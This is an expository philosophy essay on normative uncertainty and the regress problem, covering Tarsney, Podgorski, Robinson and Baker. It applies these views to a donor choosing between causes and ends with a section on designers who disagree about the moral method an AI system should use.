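The case comes from Abelard Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020). An angel that knows what is good and never lies gives Heloise a box and tells her something good will happen if she opens it. From the noise inside, she knows the box holds one of two imaginary creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. According to theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. Theory B reverses these values. Leaving the box closed is worth 0.

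Heloise should obviously open the box. But she is also evenly divided about which creature is inside, so a first-order rule that maximizes expected value according to the true theory gives opening the box an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The rule therefore requires her to leave the box closed, whichever theory is true.

The calculation is wrong because it leaves out the link between which creature is in the box and which theory is true. The angel is truthful, so the box holds an azzip if theory A is true and a buzzip if theory B is true. In a companion case, a truthful devil gives her a box and promises something bad, which reverses the link.

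| True theory | Creature | Value of opening | Probability, ignoring the link | Angel's box | Devil's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Azzip | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | Buzzip | −2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Azzip | −2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Buzzip | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Expected value of opening** | | | **−0.5** | **1** | **−2** |

Podgorski argues that a first-order rule must treat the two boxes alike, because Heloise's credences about the creature are the same in both cases. Making the rule more or less risk-averse will not change this.

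The usual versions of MFT and MEC fail in the same way if we first use Heloise's overall credences about the creature to work out what each theory recommends. To fix this, Podgorski uses, for each theory, the credences she would have if that theory were true. Tarsney's version of MEC passes the test because it averages over combinations of theories and facts, as in the table, and gives opening the angel's box a value of 1.

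Tarsney describes the objection as showing that first-order externalism can require an option that a person is correctly certain is worse than some alternative. MEC does something similar, since it requires C even though Nora is certain that either A or B is better. But unlike Heloise, Nora doesn't know which option is better. Podgorski allows for this difference by limiting his principle to cases in which a person knows which particular act she objectively ought to do.

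Podgorski also considers how a first-order externalist might escape by using the credences Heloise has on the supposition that the true theory is true. That gives the right answer for both boxes but fails elsewhere. In another of his cases, Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, but utilitarianism is true. His friend Tom, a utilitarian, suggests stealing a book that they expect to reveal the moral truth. If the book supports Tom, he will be pleased, and if it does not, he will rampage through the town. Huck expects the theft to be wrong and to cause suffering. But on the supposition that utilitarianism is true, the book will please Tom, so the revised rule requires Huck to steal it. Podgorski objects that no decent motive would make sense of this choice for someone with Huck's beliefs.

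By this standard, MEC does better even for someone who rejects it. If Nora were confident in MFT, she could still fund C because she wants a good result whichever moral theory is true.

### Robinson's reply

Tarsney calls Podgorski's objection "all but decisive". Pamela Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2022), argues that first-order externalists can answer it. Heloise knows what the angel said and is certain that it is trustworthy. These facts about the angel are enough to give opening the box a value of 1, so she need not consult her credences about creatures or theories of value. On Robinson's account, the calculation that gave −0.5 left out relevant factual information.

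Robinson supports this with a case that involves no moral uncertainty. A friend whose pies you like 90 per cent of the time offers you one from a new bakery. It is either a good pie, worth 1, or a prank pie full of ink, worth −2. The two kinds have different names, but you don't know which kind this pie is or which name the bakery uses for the prank. If you consider only the names, you treat the two kinds as equally likely, and eating the pie has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. If you consider your friend's record, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. The first result doesn't show that rules for factual uncertainty are defective, because the calculation leaves out your friend's record.

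The reply works well for the version of the case with an angel, but Tarsney's statement of the problem doesn't include one. He stipulates only that each theory is true exactly when the risky option has the outcome that the theory favours. A first-order externalist would need some other factual evidence to explain that correlation, and it is not clear that such evidence must always exist.

Robinson also thinks other cases create a harder problem. Suppose you must find your friend Zoe, who spends her Saturdays on whatever cause is worthiest and judges causes well. If relieving poverty matters most, she is probably at a homeless shelter, and if relationships matter most, she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. A change in your moral credences would then change where you ought to look. Robinson replies that moral uncertainty is irrelevant as long as the best decision procedure does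 not consult it directly. Here the procedure would consult only your credences about where Zoe is. Robinson acknowledges that this looks like a concession, because moral uncertainty can still affect what people ought to do by changing what they expect to happen.

She argues only that cases of this kind do not refute first-order externalism, not that it is true. If she is right, Tarsney must rely more on his earlier objection about people who are certain of a false moral theory. First-order externalists can reply that he also requires people to act against firm beliefs, in his case about rationality. His answer depends on the second commitment. Someone who acts against a belief about their reasons acts against something that counts from their own point of view, which need not be true of someone who acts against a belief about rationality.

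Tarsney considers whether a case like Podgorski's could show that his own view sometimes requires an act the agent is correctly certain is irrational. He answers that no consistent theory of rationality could require such an act, because an act that rationality requires is not irrational.

Direct criticism of Tarsney's paper is scarce. Weatherson, Harman, Hedden and Podgorski defended their positions before he published it, and Robinson's 2022 article replies to Podgorski. PhilArchive lists two works that cite Tarsney's article, Calvin Baker's 2024 article on expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism and a later paper by Robinson. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) describes a parallel regress for people who disagree about how to design AI systems that make moral decisions. She argues that existing strategies for the metanormative regress would stop the design regress at a point that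 is either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. Her argument counts against extending those strategies to shared design decisions, but it does not show that enkratic externalism is false of individuals.

### Which version of the principle?

Tarsney uses MEC as an example and says that another suitably general version of the enkratic principle would serve as well. He leans towards a rule based on stochastic dominance. Under this rule, an option is irrational if and only if some alternative is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one.

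For Nora, B has a 0.6 chance of scoring 10 and A has a 0.4 chance. Otherwise each scores 0, so B dominates A and she is not permitted to fund A. C is certain to score at least 9, while B has only a 0.6 chance of doing so, but only B can score 10. Neither B nor C dominates the other, so Nora may fund either, whereas MEC requires C.

Tarsney believes that the two rules agree surprisingly often in normal circumstances, and that stochastic dominance handles some problem cases better. One such case is an option with no expected value. Adding 1 point to each of its possible results produces an improved option that has no expected value either. EP2 permits both options, although the improved one is certain to be better. Stochastic dominance forbids the original. Tarsney's statement that MEC never permits a dominated option therefore holds only when the options have expected values.

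Like MEC, stochastic dominance classifies every option, so it would also stop the regress. A person who is unsure which rule is correct usually doesn't need to settle the question. When expected values are finite, no option stochastically dominates one with the highest expected choiceworthiness, so any option that MEC permits is permissible under both rules.

Other versions of the principle leave no such safe choice. Suppose one project is certain to score 10 and another has an equal chance of scoring 21 or 0. MEC requires the second, whose expected score is 10.5, but the cautious variant of MEC could require the first. According to enkratic externalism, a person's credences in these two rules do not directly affect which project she ought to fund. If MEC is correct, she must fund the second project, even if the best arguments she has seen favour the cautious variant.

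## What does the solution settle for someone choosing between causes?

Cause prioritization means comparing problems such as malaria, factory farming and future catastrophes to decide where limited money should go. Tarsney's paper does not discuss it but bears on it indirectly. A donor who is unsure which moral view is true needs a rule for combining the views, and different rules select different causes. Enkratic externalism limits how much the donor's doubts about those rules can matter.

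Suppose a donor, Omar, must choose between two projects. N treats a disease that is common now, and L reduces the risk of a catastrophe next century. Omar has a credence of 0.8 in a moral view on which people not yet born count for little, so L is worth 1, and a credence of 0.2 in a view on which they count fully, so L is worth 100. N is worth 10 on both views.

MFT selects N because Omar thinks the first view is more likely. MFO also selects N, which has a 0.8 chance of being permissible. MEC selects L, whose expected choiceworthiness is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8, against 10 for N.

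Suppose Omar is 70 per cent confident in MFT and 30 per cent confident in MEC. If he acted on the rule he finds more probable, he would fund N. But if Tarsney is right and MEC is the correct version of the enkratic principle, he must fund L. As with Nora, under MEC he should fund N instead if he thinks irrational acts are objectively bad enough. The penalty for irrationality would have to exceed 27 points, because 0.7 of it would be subtracted from L's expected value and only 0.3 from N's.

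Stochastic dominance, the version Tarsney prefers, permits either project when Omar considers these scores alone, because N is certain to score at least 10 and only L can score 100. Enkratic externalism therefore does not settle the choice between N and L by itself. It implies that some rule is correct for Omar whatever he thinks of it, and his choice of cause depends on which rule that is.

### Putting rival views on one scale

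The result also depends on how the two views' scores compare. In the figures above, present people matter equally on both views, and future people matter far more on the second. Omar could instead interpret the second view as one on which present people matter much less than on the first. If he divides that view's scores by ten, N scores 1 and L scores 10. L is still ten times as good as N on that view, but MEC now selects N.

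| Scores on the second view | Expected score of N | Expected score of L | MEC selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| N 10, L 100 | 10 | 20.8 | L |
| N 1, L 10 | 8.2 | 2.8 | N |
| Credence of 0.1 in each scaling | 9.1 | 11.8 | L |

If Omar is unsure which scaling is right, L ranks higher as long as he assigns more than a third of his credence in the second view to the larger scaling.

In the 2019 draft, Tarsney listed several ways to fix the scale. Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range of scores, and MacAskill proposed giving every theory the same variance. Other methods compare theories by their content, and another possibility is that the correct comparison is a brute fact. When there are only two options, equalizing either the range or the variance makes the gap between N and L equally large on both views. The view with more credence then always determines the choice, so MEC selects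 N.

Omar could be certain of MEC and still be unsure which of these methods to use. Each method, combined with MEC, gives a different second-order norm. If he needs a further rule to choose between them, the regress begins again. This was the more serious of the two gaps Tarsney examined in the draft.

One response is that a particular method of comparing theories binds everyone, just as MEC does. Tarsney thought this much less plausible than the same claim about MEC, because no such method seems to be part of the concept of rationality. He preferred to use MEC to handle the doubt, by averaging over the possible scalings, as in the last row of the table. But averaging seems circular here, since Omar can average the results of two methods only if those results are already on one scale.

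Tarsney's answer relies on MacAskill's "universal scale" approach, on which all moral theories assign options degrees of the same property, choiceworthiness, and differ only in how much they assign to each option. The two scalings of Omar's second view are then two different moral views that rank the projects in the same order. Omar now has three views that he knows how to compare, where before he had two that he didn't know how to compare. His doubt about the scale has become a doubt about his objective reasons, and MEC takes that kind of doubt into account.

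Tarsney said he was not entirely sure of this answer. He did not find MacAskill's metaphysical defence of the universal scale fully convincing, though he suspected that something like it was correct. He thought a proper defence would need at least another paper, and concluded only that his view had "reasonable prospects" of avoiding a regress about scales. In the 2024 version, he discussed the matter only in a footnote, where he recommended the universal scale without repeating these reservations. He also conceded there that, without some way of comparing theories, it is usually indeterminate which option maximizes expected choiceworthiness.

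The footnote also cites Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) for ideas that would serve the same purpose. Carr proposes a form of MEC that does not depend on comparisons between theories. On this approach, Omar can be uncertain directly about how much N and L matter, without first dividing his credence among theories and then looking for an exchange rate between them. This would remove the question that restarted the regress. Omar would still have to decide how confident to be that L matters ten times as much as N, and a small change in that confidence could change his choice.

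Neither proposal helps much if Omar suspects there is no fact about how the views compare. Averaging two scalings would misrepresent his doubt, which is about whether any scaling is correct. If he is right, neither project has greater expected choiceworthiness, and EP2, Tarsney's full statement of MEC, permits both. The regress does not return, but the rule gives him no reason to prefer one cause.

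Stochastic dominance, Tarsney's preferred rule, requires a more fully specified common scale than MEC does, because anyone using it must know where each theory's zero lies as well as the size of its units. Adding 100 to every score on one view never changes MEC's ranking, since it raises all the options by the same amount, but it can change which option dominates. In Nora's case, B dominated A. If we add 100 to the scores on T2 and T3, A is certain to score at least 10 while B still has a 0.4 chance of scoring 0, so B no longer dominates and Nora may fund A.

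### Small credences in enormous stakes

A universal scale makes another problem worse. Suppose Omar puts 0.198 of his credence in the scaled-down second view and only 0.002 in a version with the original scores multiplied by 1,000. On that version N is worth 10,000 and L 100,000, so N's expected score is about 28 and L's is about 203. The 0.002 credence supplies 200 of L's points, and without it N would be well ahead.

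A rule is "fanatical" if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine a choice. In Pascal's Mugging, for example, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. If you maximize expected value and give the promise any credence, you will hand over the wallet if the promised benefit is large enough. Similarly, someone who follows MEC will let a moral theory they find very unlikely determine their choice if its stakes are high enough.

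Infinite stakes pose an even worse problem. Someone might have a little credence in a theory on which funding L is infinitely good and a little in one on which it is infinitely bad, and the same may be true of N. The expected choiceworthiness of each project is then undefined. MacAskill and colleagues conceded that this problem "simply breaks MEC" unless someone solves it. With both values undefined, EP2 would stop the regress by permitting Omar to fund any cause.

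MacAskill and colleagues expected the best solution to fanaticism under uncertainty about facts to be the best one under moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this is doubtful. We could require every moral theory to have an upper limit on its scores, but some serious theories have none. On total utilitarianism, for example, each additional happy person makes the world better by as much as the last, however many there already are. A donor with any credence in such a theory would face fanaticism again.

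A donor also cannot set aside the high-stakes theories by claiming to know that they are false. You may know that the mugger is lying, but Baker argues that nobody knows that every theory that absolutely forbids certain acts is false, or that longtermism is false. Longtermism is roughly the view that effects on the far future make many present choices extremely important. Magnified versions of ordinary theories are especially hard to rule out. The same acts are right for the same reasons under a theory and its magnified version, so the usual ways of testing moral theories cannot tell them apart.

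Baker adds that if you reject a theory because its stakes are just high enough to count as fanatical, you would have made the same judgement about one whose stakes fall just short, so your belief is too unreliable to be knowledge. This second argument is weaker because it concerns only theories near the borderline. A donor might still know that theories far beyond it are false.

A more promising remedy is to cap the value of the stakes in the decision rule instead of in the theories. Baker considers an agent with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The first option scores 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one, and the second scores 5 and 1,000,000. Under MEC, the second option wins, with an expected score of about 15 against about 10. Baker then applies a function that barely changes small scores but never exceeds 100. The first option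 now gets 9.97 and the second about 5, so the option that the moderate theory favors wins.

The cap also makes the rule insensitive to differences between very large stakes. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which the first option is worth 100,000 and the second nothing, and 0.51 in a theory on which the second is worth 10,000 and the first nothing. Both large scores become almost exactly 100, the cap, so the second option wins by 51 to 49 despite the tenfold difference in stakes.

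Baker's other objection to the cap leads back to the regress. The agent should be unsure whether the capped rule or MEC is correct. As the stakes of the fanatical theory grow, the choice becomes increasingly important by MEC's measure but hardly more important by the capped rule's. If she weighs the two rules by their stakes, MEC will tend to win and bring back the fanaticism. Baker, citing Tarsney's paper, suggests a possible escape. If the true decision theory binds people whatever they believe about it, there is no higher-order rule for weighing the capped rule against MEC, and the agent should follow whichever is true.

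Enkratic externalism allows this escape only if the true rule is not fanatical. Tarsney does not defend that condition, though he says his argument would work as well with a rule that ignored negligible probabilities as it does with MEC. If MEC is correct as it stands, Omar is rationally required to fund L, even if he thinks it absurd that a credence of 0.002 should decide where his money goes. Under enkratic externalism, that belief does not excuse him because it is a belief about rationality.

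Equalizing the theories' ranges or variances avoids fanaticism by giving equal weight to theories held with equal credence. Baker objects that this ignores stakes altogether. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding ethics of famine relief and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that recommends taking it easy. Intuitively, she should devote many more resources to helping people than to bowling, but normalization gives the two outlooks equal weight.

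A defender of MEC could also accept fanaticism. Baker points out that research into high-stakes moral theories would then become a top priority, and the search for ever larger infinities would lead from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. Baker concludes that MEC is considerably less plausible than rivals that avoid the problem, such as MFT. But these rivals have their own difficulties, and what MFT recommends still depends on how finely a donor divides up theories.

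### How stochastic dominance treats Omar's choice

Stochastic dominance may do better. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney argues that this rule usually agrees with expected value but does not require people to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains. His argument depends on background uncertainty. A donor who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure what that total is, for reasons unrelated to the donation.

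Suppose Omar's uncertainty about the rest of the world is independent of which moral view is true and symmetric around zero, with the probability of a total falling by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1,000 points further from zero. With the original scores, funding N reduces the chance of ending below any given negative total by about 1 per cent, and funding L reduces it by about 2 per cent. L also raises the chance of exceeding any very high total by more than N does, and gives a better chance of exceeding every total in between. L now stochastically dominates N, so Omar must fund L, as MEC requires.

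The second view might instead be one in which Omar has a credence of one in a million and on which L is worth a billion. MEC would still require L, because its expected score would be about 1,001, against 10 for N. But L would reduce the chance of a very bad total by only about 0.1 per cent, while N would still reduce it by 1 per cent. L would therefore not dominate N, and Omar could permissibly fund N.

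This comes close to what Baker asks for, a rule that responds to stakes without letting the smallest credences decide everything. What the rule requires depends on how uncertain the donor is about everything else. If Omar's background uncertainty were a hundred times narrower, L would not dominate even with the original scores. Where neither option dominates, the rule permits both, so Omar may follow a fanatical theory but doesn't have to.

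### Parliaments and bargains

Some people who work on cause prioritization use procedures that do not maximize an expectation. In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to a donor's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have developed a related approach that treats moral theories as parties to a bargain. These procedures are most useful when a donor can divide a budget.

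To illustrate bargaining, suppose Omar can give a share x of his money to L and the rest to N, and that scores rise in proportion to spending. His budget then scores 10 − 9x on the first view and 10 + 90x on the second. One standard formula from bargaining theory raises each party's gain to the power of its bargaining weight and multiplies the results. If nothing is funded unless the parties agree, Omar should maximize (10 − 9x)^0.8 × (10 + 90x)^0.2. This gives x = 2/15, so about 13 per cent of the money goes to L, whereas MEC would give L everything and MFT would give it nothing.

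Dividing the second view's scores by ten, or multiplying them by a million, does not change this answer. Bargaining of this kind therefore avoids both the problem of scale and fanaticism. But the result depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If each view would then control a share of the budget equal to its credence, L would start with 20 per cent and keep it, because any change would make one party worse off. A donor can be unsure which starting point is right, and this raises the same difficulty as being unsure about MEC.

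Rethink Priorities, a research organization, published an online moral parliament tool in 2024 that lets users choose both the weight of each moral outlook and the procedure for dividing a budget. A donor can try several procedures to see whether doubt about the rule matters in practice. If every plausible procedure gives L some money, the donor can be fairly confident in giving L something. If the procedures disagree, the donor still has to pick one.

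A bargaining rule that specified its starting point and how to break ties would classify every option, so it would stop the regress just as MEC does. But it would be harder to defend as a version of the enkratic principle, because it would not respond to reasons in proportion to their strength. Its answer would stay the same even if one view's reasons became a million times stronger.

### Limits on thinking time

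An actual donor also has to decide how long to think. Tarsney left this question to a companion paper, *Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness: A Guide for Bounded Agents*, which was an unpublished manuscript when he cited it in 2019.

MEC limits how much further moral thought is worth. If Omar could learn for certain which of his two original views is true, there is a 0.8 probability that he would fund N and a 0.2 probability that he would fund L, for an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. Funding L now has an expected score of 20.8. Certainty would therefore be worth only 7.2 points to him, and he should not give up more than that in delay or lost donations to get it.

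Time spent deciding between MEC and MFT is different because, on Tarsney's view, changing Omar's mind about them does not by itself change which project he ought to fund. If he already follows MEC, studying the debate gains him nothing unless it also changes his beliefs about his objective reasons. If he is about to follow MFT, the same study could be very valuable, because it might lead him to fund L. Enkratic externalism settles how valuable the study is, but Omar cannot tell in advance which case he is in without relying on one of the rules he doubts.

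### A parallel regress in the design of AI

Unlike one person choosing between causes, people who design AI systems to make moral decisions have to choose together. They may disagree about which decisions the system should make and which method it should use. Robinson's earlier paper, *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of method. Designers can apply a moral theory and largely ignore the disagreement, look for a compromise between the opposing sides, or treat the disagreement as evidence about what is morally true. Robinson argues that designers should compare these methods by their moral risks. But designers can disagree about the methods too, which leads to the parallel regress in *The AI-design regress*. Robinson argues there that the regress arises because designers should avoid arbitrary choices, and she proposes a new strategy to replace the existing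 ones she rejects.

An extension of Omar's case shows why a rule for individuals may not be enough. Suppose two people are designing a system to distribute donations. Both accept MEC and the original scores, but one has a credence of 0.2 in the second view and the other has 0.05. The expected score of L is 20.8 for the first designer and 5.95 for the second, while N scores 10 for both. The first therefore wants the system to fund L and the second wants it to fund N, though each responds correctly to their own beliefs. If they averaged their credences, L would win with about 13.4, but averaging is a further method that either could reject. Enkratic externalism specifies what each designer may rationally choose, but not whose credences the system should use.
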